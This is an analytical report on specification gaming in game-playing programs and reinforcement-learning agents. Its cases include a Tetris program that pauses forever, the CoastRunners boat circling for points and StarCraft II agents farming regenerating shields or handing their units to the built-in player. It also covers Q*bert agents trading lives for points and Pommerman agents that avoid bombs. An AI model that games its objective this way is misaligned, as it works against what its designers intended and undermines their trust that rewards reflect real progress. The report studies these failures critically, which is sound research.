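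In Tetris, pieces made of four squares fall one at a time into a well, and the player turns and shifts them to fill complete rows, which then disappear. The game ends when the stack blocks the next piece from entering. Murphy ran Nintendo's version with the settings he had developed for Super Mario Bros. The program first spent several seconds going in and out of the menu. It then placed pieces in a way Murphy judged worse than random, and it completed no rows. As the stack neared the top, its play became slightly more sensible, probably because some of the futures it simulated now reached the end of the game. Right before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused.

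Murphy attributes the poor stacking to the few points the game gives for each piece placed, which let the program raise its objective by putting pieces down quickly, wherever they landed. In an online discussion, *NES-game playing AI [video link and AI-boxing-related comment]*, one commenter added that the search may not have looked far enough ahead to reach the higher reward for completing rows. The way the program combined its orderings may also have contributed. The simplest scoring rule Murphy describes counts how many orderings rose, ignoring by how much. If the final version worked similarly, completing a row would have been worth little more than dropping a piece.

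Murphy explains the pausing in his discussion of Bubble Bobble, which the program also paused. A paused game probably looks like modest progress because some bytes, such as the music cursor, keep advancing. This probably applies to Tetris too, although Murphy does not identify the bytes that kept rising there. A small rise would have been enough, since every future in which the game continued soon led to a loss and presumably to a reset of much of what the orderings measured.

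The program could pause because the person in the recording had pressed Start to get through the menus, and the same button pauses the game. Murphy was reluctant to ban the button and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead. He did not test either change.

So the bad stacking and the pause have different explanations. The program stacked badly because its search was poor at Tetris, and another policy would have done better under the same objective. But once the next piece was certain to end the game, pausing was the best move left. Another commenter in the online discussion argued that the program would still have paused even if its search had been deep enough to complete rows. That is true once the board is lost, but such a program would have taken much longer to reach that point.

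### Tetris has no winning state

A better player could have postponed the loss but not won. *Tetris is Hard, Even to Approximate* (Demaine, Hohenberger and Liben-Nowell, 2008) explains that a normal game of Tetris cannot be won because the pieces keep coming until the player loses. In December 2023, 13-year-old Willis Gibson became the first person to make Nintendo's version crash, which is the nearest anyone has come to beating it.

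Mathematicians have asked whether a perfect player could continue forever if the pieces never sped up. This is possible with some sets of pieces, such as only squares and straight bars, but the two zigzag pieces, S and Z, make it impossible in general. Brzustowski proved that a computer can force a loss with these two alone if it chooses pieces in response to the player's moves. Burgiel then showed that the computer doesn't need to respond to the player, because alternating S and Z on a standard board eventually ends the game wherever the player puts them.

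*A Closer Look at Tetris* (Tsuruda, 2010) outlines Burgiel's argument for the usual well of 10 columns and 20 rows. Burgiel divides the columns into five lanes, each two columns wide. A zigzag piece can lie flat, or it can stand upright within one lane or across two. The column heights can never differ too much, which limits the player to 120 pieces that lie flat or cross lanes.

All the other pieces must stand inside lanes. An S fits neatly on top of another S, and a Z on top of another Z. But five lanes cannot be shared equally between the two kinds, so the lanes of one kind fill up faster. After at most 240 pieces, the player has to put an S in a Z lane or the reverse, which leaves a hole. Only the 120 exceptional pieces can fill such holes, at most two each, and the well cannot contain more than 50 holes at once. A game can therefore have at most 50 + 2 × 120 = 290 holes, and it must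 end within

240 × 290 = 69,600 pieces.

If the well is already partly full when the alternating sequence starts, the limit is about 127,000 pieces. An infinite random sequence of pieces contains a run like this with probability 1, so almost every game must end. But the wait would be extremely long, because with seven equally likely pieces, the chance that the next 127,000 follow this pattern is about 1 in 10 to the power of 107,000. Murphy's program lost because it did not complete any rows, not because Tetris is unwinnable.

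The theorem matters more for an agent with a survival reward, because it shows that playing Tetris always carries some risk of losing. If the agent can pause, has no time limit and earns nothing except for surviving, its best policy is to pause from the first piece onwards. Without the pause button, the same reward would require skill. Demaine and colleagues proved that placing as many pieces as possible before losing is NP-complete, even when the player knows all the coming pieces. Nobody has found an efficient general solution to any NP-complete problem. Their proof applies to boards of any size that may start partly filled.

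### What the usual account gets wrong

Playfun did not use reinforcement learning, though Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* includes it among examples of reinforcement learning agents that exploited their reward functions. The article says that Murphy used high scores to teach programs to play, and that the Tetris program paused "to prevent itself from ever losing". Playfun searched again at every step, using an exact copy of the game to see what would happen, rather than gradually improving a policy over thousands of games. The closest it came to learning during play was to adjust how often it used each snippet.

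The score was only part of the program's objective, and it counted only to the extent that its bytes appeared in the orderings, alongside counters and anything else that had gone up in the recording. The program received no reward for surviving. After finishing level 1-2 of Super Mario Bros. for the first time, Mario jumped straight into the first pit of 1-3. Murphy believes this was the best future the program had found, because lives were not part of the objective and dying only set Mario back by a screen. In Bubble Bobble, the program wasted lives early on because dying looked like a quick way to reach the corner where the character reappears. Scimeca, in *If an NES game keeps score, this AI can own it*, reports similar behaviour in Gradius, a shooting game, where the program, when trapped by bullets, killed itself until it was down to one life.

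The program therefore avoided losing only when losing would undo enough of the progress its orderings measured. Losing in Tetris or losing the last life in Bubble Bobble did this, but losing one of several lives often did not.

The program's objective and most of its moves came from a recording of a human player, so other accounts give the program too much credit. Yirka (2013), in *Programmer creates lexicographic ordering code to play early Nintendo games*, wrote that the code only examines the console's memory and uses it to teach itself how to succeed.

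### The same program in other games

Murphy reported results for all seven games he had tried by then. He had developed the method on Super Mario Bros., and for each of the other games he reported the program's first run, with the same settings. He therefore did not pick the Tetris case for its strangeness from a large set of unpublished results.

The program did well in several of these games. It finished the first level of Super Mario Bros. every time, and its latest version finished the second in all of about three attempts. It also found that Mario can defeat an enemy above him as long as he is moving downwards, and used this to bounce to a platform he couldn't otherwise reach. It finished several levels of Adventure Island, another game about running to the right and avoiding obstacles. In such games, the player's position in the level tends to increase with progress, often within the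 13 seconds that the search could cover.

In Pac-Man, the program dodged ghosts very precisely while there were dots nearby. Eventually it got so far from the remaining dots that none of the futures it considered reached one, and it ran into the ghosts with 13 dots left. In Karate Kid, the aim is to reduce the opponent's health, but the orderings could only represent numbers that go up. The program still got further than the recording had.

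Bubble Bobble is the best comparison with Tetris. The player traps monsters in bubbles and pops them, and there is no obvious direction to go. At first the program tended to hide in the bottom-left corner, but it was soon jumping around the level almost like a human player. It reached level 5, although the recording ended at the start of level 4. On its last life, it paused for about 1,000 frames when its prospects were poor. At ten frames per round, this gave the search about 100 more rounds to replace bad futures with new ones. It then found a good one, resumed the game and quickly killed three monsters. Pausing helped because there was still a way out, whereas in Tetris no amount of searching could have found one.

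The only game in the set without a clear aim is Color a Dinosaur, in which the player colours in parts of a picture. The program coloured two dinosaurs, apparently at random. Murphy joked that any colouring is right, so the result cannot be called good or degenerate play without a further criterion.

In *Learnfun and Playfun*, a talk summary, Murphy said that the approach works on dozens of games without modification, and called some of the results impressive and others hilariously bad.

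### The circling boat

The second case comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote while at the AI company OpenAI. It describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress along the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning agents.

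The agent found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, and it timed its laps to hit them again as soon as they reappeared. Although the boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, the agent scored 20 percent higher, on average, than human players.

OpenAI also made a stronger claim, that the agent scored higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way. This claim matters more for deciding whether the agent had exploited its objective or had merely failed to learn to race. People trying to win a race may not be trying to get the highest score, so outscoring them by 20 percent does not prove that circling earns more points than racing. If the stronger claim is correct, circling did earn more. It may still not have been the best policy, since the agent might have scored even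 higher by circling for most of the episode and then finishing.

Clark and Amodei wrote a short post to illustrate a problem, and did not report several things that a reader would need in order to check or repeat the result:

- which learning algorithm they used and how long the agent trained;
- how many training runs they did, and how many of them ended in the lagoon;
- the scores, the length of an episode and the time the targets took to reappear;
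- how many people played, how good they were, and whether they were trying to finish or to score;
- how the researchers determined the highest score possible for someone who completes the course;
- any run with a different reward, such as one for progress or for finishing.

Without the scores and timings, it is impossible to say how large a bonus for finishing would have made racing worth more than circling.

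The post suggests some remedies but does not report testing them on the boat. The agent could imitate people, most of whom would try to finish the race. People could evaluate its play, and Clark and Amodei thought that even a small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that finishing is usually the aim. But they noted that an agent that has played many games in which driving off the road carries only a small penalty may wrongly conclude that the same is true where the consequences are more serious.

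A human demonstration does not always help. Murphy's program took its objective and most of its moves from a recording of a person playing, and it still paused Tetris. Clark and Amodei, however, suggested copying what people do, whereas Murphy's program inferred what the person was trying to increase and then searched for other ways to increase it. The search could reach situations that were not in the recording, such as a paused game with a nearly full board, where the inferred objective was a poor guide.

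### How later accounts changed the boat race

Some retellings differ from the original in ways that affect the lesson. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and that this changed the best policy to going in circles. In its post, OpenAI described the points as the game's own score and did not mention any added reward. If the points had been added to a reward for finishing, potential-based shaping could have removed the incentive to circle. But the points were the objective itself, so the researchers would have had to replace it.

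Dharna and colleagues, whose 2026 collection aims to verify such anecdotes, call CoastRunners an Atari game and associate it with the Arcade Learning Environment. In the original post, OpenAI says it had started using Universe, its own software for measuring and training agents, and introduces CoastRunners as one of the games it was training on. Dharna and colleagues also misquote the post, changing the score "the player earned" to the score "the agent earned", though this makes little difference to the meaning. More importantly, they suggest, plausibly but without testing it, that the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been laid out slightly differently or the course had had no lagoon.

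The AI Incident Database's *Incident 65* lists OpenAI as the system's developer, its deployer and the party harmed. An automatic classification places the incident after deployment, although the game was part of an internal benchmark. The entry's only source is the original blog post. All these accounts rely on that post, so their number does not strengthen the evidence.

### What a single case can establish

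OpenAI assumed that a high score in a boat race would go with racing well, and one agent showed that it need not. It is hard to estimate how often this happens from a single agent, especially one whose behaviour was striking enough to publish. If a laboratory trains agents on 50 games, and each game has an independent 2% chance of producing something bizarre, the chance of at least one such result is about 64%. OpenAI described CoastRunners as one of the games it was training on, but did not say how many others there were or whether the agents behaved as intended in them. Murphy's complete list of seven games is more informative, but seven games, mostly with one run each, are far too few to estimate a rate.

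A single case also cannot show which change would have prevented the behaviour. The boat game had a lagoon, reappearing targets and a score that did not depend on progress. Any of these, or unreported details of the training, might have been essential. Finding out requires changing one of them and training again.

Murphy came across a comparison of this kind by accident. In the second level of Super Mario Bros., earlier versions of his program had Mario jump onto a ledge to collect four coins and then stay there, jumping against a wall, until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends on the problem and added a procedure for revising recent moves, which did not help. While writing the paper, he found a mistake in how learnfun calculated its weights. It had treated every ordering as if it started from zero, so an ordering that started high and then fell could still receive a large weight.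 After he corrected the mistake, Mario collected the coins and almost immediately jumped back down to continue the level. The faulty weights had largely caused what looked like a weakness of the search. The Tetris run already used the corrected version, so this mistake does not explain the pause.

The only comparable test for the boat uses a much simpler game. Leike and colleagues (2017) created AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of small environments in which the agent cannot see the measure that the researchers use to judge it. In one of them, a boat race, a square track runs around a wall on a five-by-five grid. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 3 for entering one of four arrow tiles in the direction of the arrow. The hidden measure counts net progress around the track. An agent can exploit the visible reward by stepping on and off the same arrow, which earns points without net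 progress.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) trained ten agents on the hidden measure instead, and all ten went around the track as intended. The paper used this reward because an agent trained only on the visible one discovers the exploit by itself. In this small game, changing the reward was enough to change the behaviour. The result is weaker evidence about CoastRunners, because the designers of the small race built the exploit into it on purpose.

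The exploit in the small race may earn no more than racing does. If the track has eight tiles, as a ring around a single block of wall would, a full lap earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points in eight moves. Stepping on and off one arrow earns 3 − 2 = 1 point in two moves, which is the same rate, so the visible reward would give the agent no reason to prefer racing.

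## Training experiments in which agents stalled, hid or avoided fighting

Training experiments provide more evidence than the Tetris and boat cases because the researchers usually state the reward and count wins. Readers can then check whether a passive agent had found the best policy or missed a better one. In StarCraft II and in Pommerman, a game about laying bombs, passive agents had mostly failed to learn. In a tennis simulation, cautious play won matches. Several agents trained only to survive were very active because their games had no safe place to wait.

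### StarCraft II: flying buildings and undisturbed workers

In StarCraft II, players gather minerals and gas, build a base and an army, and try to destroy the other side's buildings. Vinyals and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play full matches against the game's easiest built-in opponent, using one of two rewards. The first gave 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and matches that reached 30 minutes counted as ties. The second was the game's own score. The researchers ran each of three neural-network designs 100 times with randomly chosen settings, for 600 million steps per run. Even the best agents did not learn to win a single match under either reward.

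The most successful agent trained on wins and losses played the Terrans, a faction whose buildings can fly. It avoided constant defeat by flying its buildings out of the enemy's range, which made it hard for the opponent to win before time ran out.

A tie is worth 1 more than a loss, so hiding was an improvement for an agent that would otherwise lose. An agent that fights, winning a share w of its matches and losing the rest, gets an average reward of 2w − 1, which is better than a tie only if w is above one half. But hiding was not the best policy under this reward, because a win was worth more than a tie and the opponent was the weakest one available. The agents had failed to learn how to win, probably because they received so little feedback. At about three actions a second, a 30-minute match contains some 5,400 decisions, and the only reward comes after the last one.

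Workers are already mining when a match begins, and most of the agents trained on the score let them continue and built nothing more. Vinyals and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a small practice game that rewards the total minerals and gas collected within a time limit, where it was clearly not the best policy. One network design learned to produce more workers and send them to mine, and its best agent collected 3,978 on average, compared with about 3,350 for the other two designs. A novice human tester collected 6,880, and a professional player 7,566.

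The agents in the full game were probably stuck for a similar reason. A clumsy order immediately takes existing workers away from mining, so leaving them alone is an easy first improvement. The next improvement, building more workers, is harder to find because the agent must spend minerals that it recovers only later.

These results are from 2017, and Vinyals and colleagues suggested that recordings of human matches might help. DeepMind's 2019 program AlphaStar started from such recordings, and Dharna and colleagues list it among the programs able to challenge top human players.

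### Pommerman: avoiding the only weapon

Pommerman is a research version of the console game Bomberman. Four players start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, behind walls, some solid and some wooden. At each step a player moves, waits or lays a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps later in the shape of a cross, destroying wood and killing any player in the way, including the one who laid it. An agent needs bombs to clear a path out of its corner as well as to attack. The match ends after 800 steps if nobody has won.

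Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues (2018) noted in *Pommerman* that laying bombs is highly correlated with losing, even though players must use bombs well to win. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) described not placing bombs as a local optimum that agents commonly learn, in *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS*. They credited this observation to Resnick and colleagues and gave no figures, so it is unclear how common the behaviour was.

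The likely reason is that an agent moving at random often kills itself with its own bomb. Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated how often in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. After laying the bomb, the agent can move in four directions or stand still at each of the next nine steps, which makes 5⁹, or about 2 million, possible sequences. From a typical starting position, about 40% of these leave the agent on a square that the flames will reach. In the middle of an empty board, 16% do, and in a long corridor only one of the 2 million sequences is safe.

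An agent may need to lay eight bombs to reach an opponent. If each bomb has a 40% chance of killing the agent, it survives all eight in fewer than 2% of attempts, and it still has to win the fight. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, sitting in the corner leads to a draw, and an agent that survives its eight bombs always wins. Attacking is then better only if the risk per bomb is below about 8%. An agent that stops laying bombs before its risk falls that low also loses the practice it needs to lower it.

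Discounting adds to the problem. Gao and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so a death ten steps away counts as about −0.35, while a victory 100 steps away counts as about 0.00003. They added smaller rewards, including 0.5 for killing an opponent, 0.01 for blasting a piece of wood and, to discourage camping, 0.001 for moving to a square the agent had not visited recently. But the reward for a piece of wood alone justifies placing a bomb only if the risk of dying from it is below 1%.

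Gao and colleagues then trained agents against opponents that never moved. After five days of training, the agents had not won a game. Other agents, trained on the same reward but with a filter that removed moves sure to lead to death, learned to win. The filter only narrows an agent's choices, so the unfiltered agents could have played the same way and had missed a better policy. Gao and colleagues reported wins but did not count bombs, so the experiment does not establish whether the unfiltered agents had stopped laying bombs or were still blowing themselves up.

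Two other experiments improved play by changing how the agent learned. Kartal and colleagues used a smaller board with two players. They trained 24 copies of an agent in parallel. One copy chose its moves using a short search through possible futures and was also trained to imitate those moves. All the copies shared what they learned, and the agents improved faster than they did without the search.

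Resnick, Raileanu and colleagues (2018), in *Backplay*, gave agents 1 for a win and −1 for any other result, including running out of time. Apart from any effect of discounting, a draw was therefore no better than dying, yet agents trained in the ordinary way still learned nothing of note. The researchers kept the same reward but started training games near the end of recorded matches, where victory was close, and gradually moved the starting point back. These agents learned to win and developed a style of "throwing" bombs at their opponents. On ten boards they had not trained on, they won 416 of 1,000 games against three copies of a competition winner.

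The opponents an agent meets early in training can also affect whether it becomes passive. The agent in *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) learned by imitation, then trained against simple opponents before facing harder ones. A version that skipped the simple opponents quickly forgot how to explore and lay bombs. This is more direct evidence of agents becoming passive than the failure to win in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

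The same paper also includes a case in which waiting made sense. Its agent ranged widely over the board when its opponents could not break out of their own corners. It explored less against opponents that would come to it, because it could wait for them. The agent could attack when it had to, though someone who had seen only the second kind of match might have called it passive.

An agent can even win without laying any bombs. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) report in *Skynet* that this is not difficult to learn against SimpleAgent, the game's standard computer opponent. The agent blocks SimpleAgent diagonally, and SimpleAgent gets stuck on a bomb it has just laid. The trick doesn't work on other opponents, so the researchers trained their own agent, also called Skynet, against opponents that dodged bombs and never laid any. Skynet won fewer than 20% of these games, and nearly all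 the others were draws, which gave it no reward. Even so, a team of two Skynets took second place among the learning agents in a 2018 competition.

Peng, Pang and colleagues (2018) observed in *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* that agents learned to escape explosions early in training and picked up other skills much more slowly. One of those later skills was kicking an opponent's bomb back at them, which lets an agent attack without laying its own bomb. *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024) later combined increasingly difficult training with games between learning agents.

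### A tennis agent that won by playing safe

Failed learning is a less obvious explanation when an agent wins nearly every match. In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, independent researcher Mohan (2025) describes a tennis simulation he built. The agent chooses a type of shot, and the program draws the outcome at random. The opponent's skill shifts the odds, but the opponent does not adapt to the agent. Against an opponent of balanced skill, the trained agent won all 50 matches in one test and 98.2% of 500 in another.

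It did so by playing very defensively. About 94% of its returns of serve were blocks, the safest option, and more than 60% of its rally shots were defensive lobs. Mohan puts the figure for professional players at roughly 5 to 15%. However, around 90% of the agent's serves were flat and wide, the serve most likely to win the point outright and also the most likely to lose it.

Mohan explains the caution mainly by the reward, which he describes as punishing a lost point heavily and paying only moderately for a won one. His own list of rewards does not support this:

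- Winning a point earns 1, plus bonuses of 0.3 to 0.8 in certain situations, including 0.4 for a winning aggressive shot.
- Losing a point costs 1, or 0.8 after an aggressive shot.
- Every shot that keeps the rally going earns 0.05.

The description better fits an earlier version, in which the penalty for losing a point was 5 and agents used block returns 87% of the time. The final agent blocked an even larger share of its returns, although Mohan writes that the new rewards led to a balanced choice of shots.

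The payment for continuing the rally is a more plausible cause. Suppose the agent plays the same shot until the point ends. If the shot wins the point with probability a and loses it with probability b, the average reward per rally is

(aW − bL + 0.05(1 − a − b))/(a + b),

where W is the reward for winning and L the cost of losing. Mohan's basic odds then give the following results, with the bonus for aggressive winners included and the other bonuses left out.

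| Shot | Wins the point | Loses the point | Share of points won | Reward per rally | Reward without the 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive lob | 6% | 5% | 55% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Neutral shot | 9% | 7% | 56% | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Aggressive shot | 16% | 15% | 52% | 0.45 | 0.34 |

The lob earns the most per rally, but only because of the 0.05 reward. Without it, the aggressive shot would earn almost four times as much.

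That still does not fully explain the agent's choice, because a match contains many rallies. A rally of lobs lasts about nine of the agent's shots and a rally of aggressive shots about three, so the lob earns about 0.05 per shot and the aggressive shot about 0.14. Mohan used a discount factor of 0.99, which also gives the agent a reason to finish a rally and move on to the next point. Attacking is worth more as long as plenty of points remain. A bonus of 0.4 for winning a long rally narrows the gap but does not close it. Mohan also mentions small penalties per step, without giving their size, and these would make long rallies less attractive. The lobbing agent may therefore not have fully learned to maximize its reward.

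Caution looks more sensible if the aim is to win matches. Both the lob and the neutral shot win a larger share of points than the aggressive shot, and small advantages add up over a match. The simulation also does little to discourage long rallies, because they tire both players about equally and the opponent cannot learn to expect a lob. Real opponents would adapt, and Mohan writes that the agent's tactics would fail against them.

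Earlier versions of the agent often reached the 750-step match limit because they kept defending instead of trying to finish points. Mohan responded with several changes, including a penalty for unfinished matches. The final agent's matches against a balanced opponent averaged about 540 steps.

Another of Mohan's results is hard to reconcile with the odds he reports. An agent trained with a simpler algorithm also relied mostly on lobs, yet it won only 1 match in 100 against the balanced opponent. Mohan lists every shot as more likely to win the point than to lose it, so even an agent choosing shots at random should win far more often. An independent rerun of the simulation would help show how far its other numbers can be trusted.

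### Survival rewards in games that punish waiting

Other agents, unlike those described so far, were rewarded only for surviving. The outcome depended largely on what happened to an agent that waited, as the hiding formula implies.

In *Visual Hide and Seek*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) varied the danger but kept the same basic reward. Their agent had to avoid a seeker in a three-dimensional arena with obstacles. It earned 0.001 for each step it survived and lost 1 when the seeker caught it. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps. The seeker followed fixed rules, chasing the agent on sight and searching the arena after losing track of it. In the basic version, the agent was slightly faster than the seeker. It learned to turn and run, and survived for 500 steps on average, compared with 41 for random play.

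The distance between the faster agent and the seeker swung back and forth, which fits a policy of standing still until the seeker comes close and then running away. A slower agent could not rely on this and spent more time out of sight near obstacles, but it hid poorly and survived for only 73 steps on average.

The researchers also tested how accurately they could tell from each agent's neural network whether the seeker could see the agent. Accuracy was 78% for the faster agent and 81% for the slower one, but about 95% for an agent of normal speed facing a seeker that searched unpredictably. Chen and colleagues conclude that a moderate disadvantage leads an agent to learn the most about its surroundings. They base this on only seven trained agents, one of which reached about 95% with an extra reward for staying out of sight.

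*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment in which both hiders and seekers learned. The hiders received a reward whenever all of them were out of sight and a penalty whenever a seeker could see one, and the seekers received the opposite. At first the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, they had learned to move boxes together and lock them in place as a shelter. After roughly another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders then learned to put the ramps out of reach before the search began.

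OpenAI reported that in its hide-and-seek experiment, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away endlessly if there was no penalty for leaving the play area. The penalty prevented this, but hiders could also wait safely in a secure shelter, so they had a reason to learn something new only when the seekers found a way in.

In Take Cover, a small scenario based on the shooting game Doom, monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs at the agent, which can move left or right and earns 1 point for each time step it survives. The room has no shelter and an agent that stands still soon gets hit, so the survival reward in effect rewards dodging. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for this scenario inside a neural network's imitation of the game. When they moved it to the real game, it survived for 1,092 time steps on average, compared with about 210 for random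 play.

The researchers also trained an agent in a version of the imitation with its randomness set very low, where the monsters failed to fire. The agent survived for 2,086 steps there, but for only 193 in the real game. It earned the same reward for each step as the successful agent, but it had not needed to dodge during training.

Hunger can also make waiting dangerous. In Neural MMO, a simulated world that Suarez, Du and colleagues introduced in 2019, agents train only to stay alive, but they have to keep finding food and water on a map they share with many competitors. Agents trained in larger populations explored more and outperformed agents from smaller populations when the researchers put them in the same world.

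Minecraft puts less pressure on a player who wants to wait. Monsters come out at night, but the player can dig a hole and close it overhead, and standing still there uses hardly any food. If survival time were the only reward, spending the whole game in the hole would be close to the best policy. This follows from the game's rules, not from an experiment with a trained agent. An agent would first have to discover how to dig and close the hole.

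Agents in Crafter, which Hafner introduced in 2021, get hungry, thirsty and tired, but the standard reward gives them something to do besides survive. An agent earns 1 the first time it unlocks each of 22 achievements in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each point of health lost and earns 0.1 for each point regained. The losses and gains cancel out, much as in potential-based shaping, so the agent cannot gain reward by repeatedly getting hurt and recovering, and it earns nothing by staying healthy in a safe spot. Hafner reported that trained agents dug tunnels and built shelters, which can protect them from zombies while they sleep, but under this reward a shelter is useful only if the agent leaves it to unlock more achievements.

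## Training experiments in which agents collected points without progressing

An agent can farm points only if something in the game keeps supplying them. In CoastRunners, the targets reappeared after the boat hit them. In other games, agents have exploited enemies that heal, extra lives awarded for points, and easy levels that restart after a death. Some published accounts include scores and training settings, while others are little more than a researcher's recollection.

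### Shields that grow back

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of 14 small battles in StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit of one army and sees only what is near that unit, while the game's built-in computer player controls the other army. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat. The researchers judge agents by the share of battles they win, but by default train them on a shaped reward, which gives points for damaging and killing enemy units and a bonus for winning.

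In six of the 14 battles, the enemies are Protoss, a faction whose units have shields. An attacker has to wear down a unit's shield before it can damage the unit's health, and the shield regenerates if the unit takes no new damage. The reward counted damage to both shields and health. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents could have killed a Protoss unit, they instead repeatedly let its shield recover and attacked it again.

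A simple comparison shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose the agents can finish the battle now for a reward F, which includes the remaining damage, the kill and the bonus for winning. They could also wait k steps while the enemy recovers s points of shield, then shoot the shield down again and finish. If the shooting takes no time, waiting returns γᵏ(s + F), which is more than F when

s > F(γ⁻ᵏ − 1).

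Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. If the wait is 20 steps, another cycle is worthwhile when the recovered shield is worth more than about 22% of F, the reward for finishing. Fifty points of shield would justify delaying a finish worth 150, but not one worth 300, so a larger bonus for winning makes the loop less attractive. Without discounting, any amount of recovered shield would be worth the wait, however large the bonus, as long as enough time remained. These calculations leave out the damage agents take from enemy fire during the wait.

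When the loop is worthwhile, the best policy is to repeat it for most of the battle and win just before time runs out, so the win rate would look perfect. Samvelyan does not say whether the agents won, which learning algorithm they used, how many training runs ended this way or how much reward they got from the loop.

Shield farming may also be hard to recognise by watching. In one battle, three long-range units face five Protoss fighters that can attack only at close range. The long-range units can win only if they keep retreating and shooting for at least 100 steps. Shields can also recover during these retreats, so farming and good play may look alike for a while.

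Dharna and colleagues write that the researchers patched the exploit but do not describe the patch. One option would be to subtract points whenever a shield recovers, so that a full cycle of damage and recovery earns nothing, much as with the potential-based bonuses described earlier. In the published results, agents trained with QMIX, the strongest algorithm in the comparison, won more than 95% of test battles in which each side had three Stalkers and five Zealots, all Protoss units. Shield farming therefore did not prevent them from winning in that scenario.

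### Letting the built-in player fight

In the same benchmark, as mentioned at the start of this report, agents ran out of the controlled area and the built-in player took over their units. Jakob Foerster, another of the benchmark's creators, recalled that the team saw rewards rising and thought the agents were learning to fight. The team discovered the trick only when they looked at the agents' behaviour.

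According to Foerster, the agents handed over control in the first experiments, which did not use reward shaping. The benchmark's unshaped reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so farming shields would have earned nothing. The agents still found a way around the task, although winning was the stated aim and their side did win more often. The researchers wanted the agents to do the fighting themselves, but the reward for winning was the same whoever fought. In a battle between equal armies, handing over control probably gave an inexperienced agent close to even odds of winning.

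In the ordinary game, an idle unit that is attacked fires back without orders. Besides repairing the boundary, Samvelyan and colleagues turned this off for the agents' units so that the agents would have to discover tactics for themselves.

Dharna and colleagues say the agents used this exploit after the researchers had patched the shield reward. This does not fit Foerster's account of the first experiments, so it is unclear whether the patch led the agents to the exploit.

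### Extra lives in Q*bert

In Q*bert, the player hops between the cubes of a pyramid and completes a level by changing the colour of every cube. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks on this and seven other Atari games. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of the network, changes each one slightly at random and has every copy play one game. It then updates the network with an average of the changes from the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving more weight to the better ones. The objective is the total score for the game, without discounting.

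One agent collected some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It let an enemy follow it until the enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy jumped after it and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned it enough points for an extra life, and it kept repeating the cycle.

How long such a loop can continue depends on how many points the game requires for an extra life. If a kill earns c points and the game gives an extra life for every E points, each cycle uses up one life and earns back c/E of a life. An agent with L lives can repeat the cycle about L/(1 − c/E) times when c is less than E. If a kill earned half the points needed for a life, three lives would last for about six cycles. If c is at least E, the agent never runs out of lives and stops only at the time limit, which was 25,000 steps in this experiment.

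The loop also depended on episodes continuing after a death, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues allowed so that agents could learn strategies that span several lives. If the episode had ended at the first death, an agent that jumped off the pyramid would have earned no more points.

The researchers did three training runs for each setting but do not report how many produced the loop or how many points it scored. They did not try to prevent it. Their aim was to compare learning algorithms by score, and they list finding solutions that exploit a game's design among the paper's contributions.

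Another Q*bert agent from the same study found a fault in the game. It completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game did not advance to the next level, the cubes started blinking, and the score rose to nearly a million within the time limit. The trick worked in only 8 of 30 test games. That success rate is consistent with the average of 263,242 points for the best training run in the paper's main comparison, where the other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

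The agent that scored points from the blinking cubes was exploiting a bug, and fixing the game would remove those points. The loop with the enemy would still work in a corrected game, because it relies only on enemies that follow the player off the edge and on extra lives awarded for points. Removing the loop would require a different reward or different rules.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues' agent for the game Alien farmed enemies for points. It picked up an item that makes the player invincible for a time, went to the place where enemies enter the maze and killed new ones as they appeared. The tactic was flawed because the agent could not tell when its invincibility ended. The researchers relate this behaviour to their use of raw scores. Some learning algorithms limit every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so that a large reward counts no more than a small one. Agents trained on raw scores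 have more reason to pursue the most valuable targets, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues' results for Seaquest look similar but have a different explanation. In most runs, the agent's submarine dived to the bottom of the sea and shot left and right, occasionally hitting an enemy, until it ran out of oxygen. The researchers consider this a local optimum that is easy to reach and hard to leave. Their best run averaged about 2,850 points, compared with about 1,200 and 950 for the other two, so at least the two lower-scoring agents had missed a better policy under the same reward.

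### Dying to replay an easy level

Losing a life can raise an agent's score even if the agent doesn't earn the life back. In Road Runner, the player flees from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) describes agents that get themselves killed at a precise moment on Level 1. The game then makes them repeat part of the level, where they score more than they would on Level 2.

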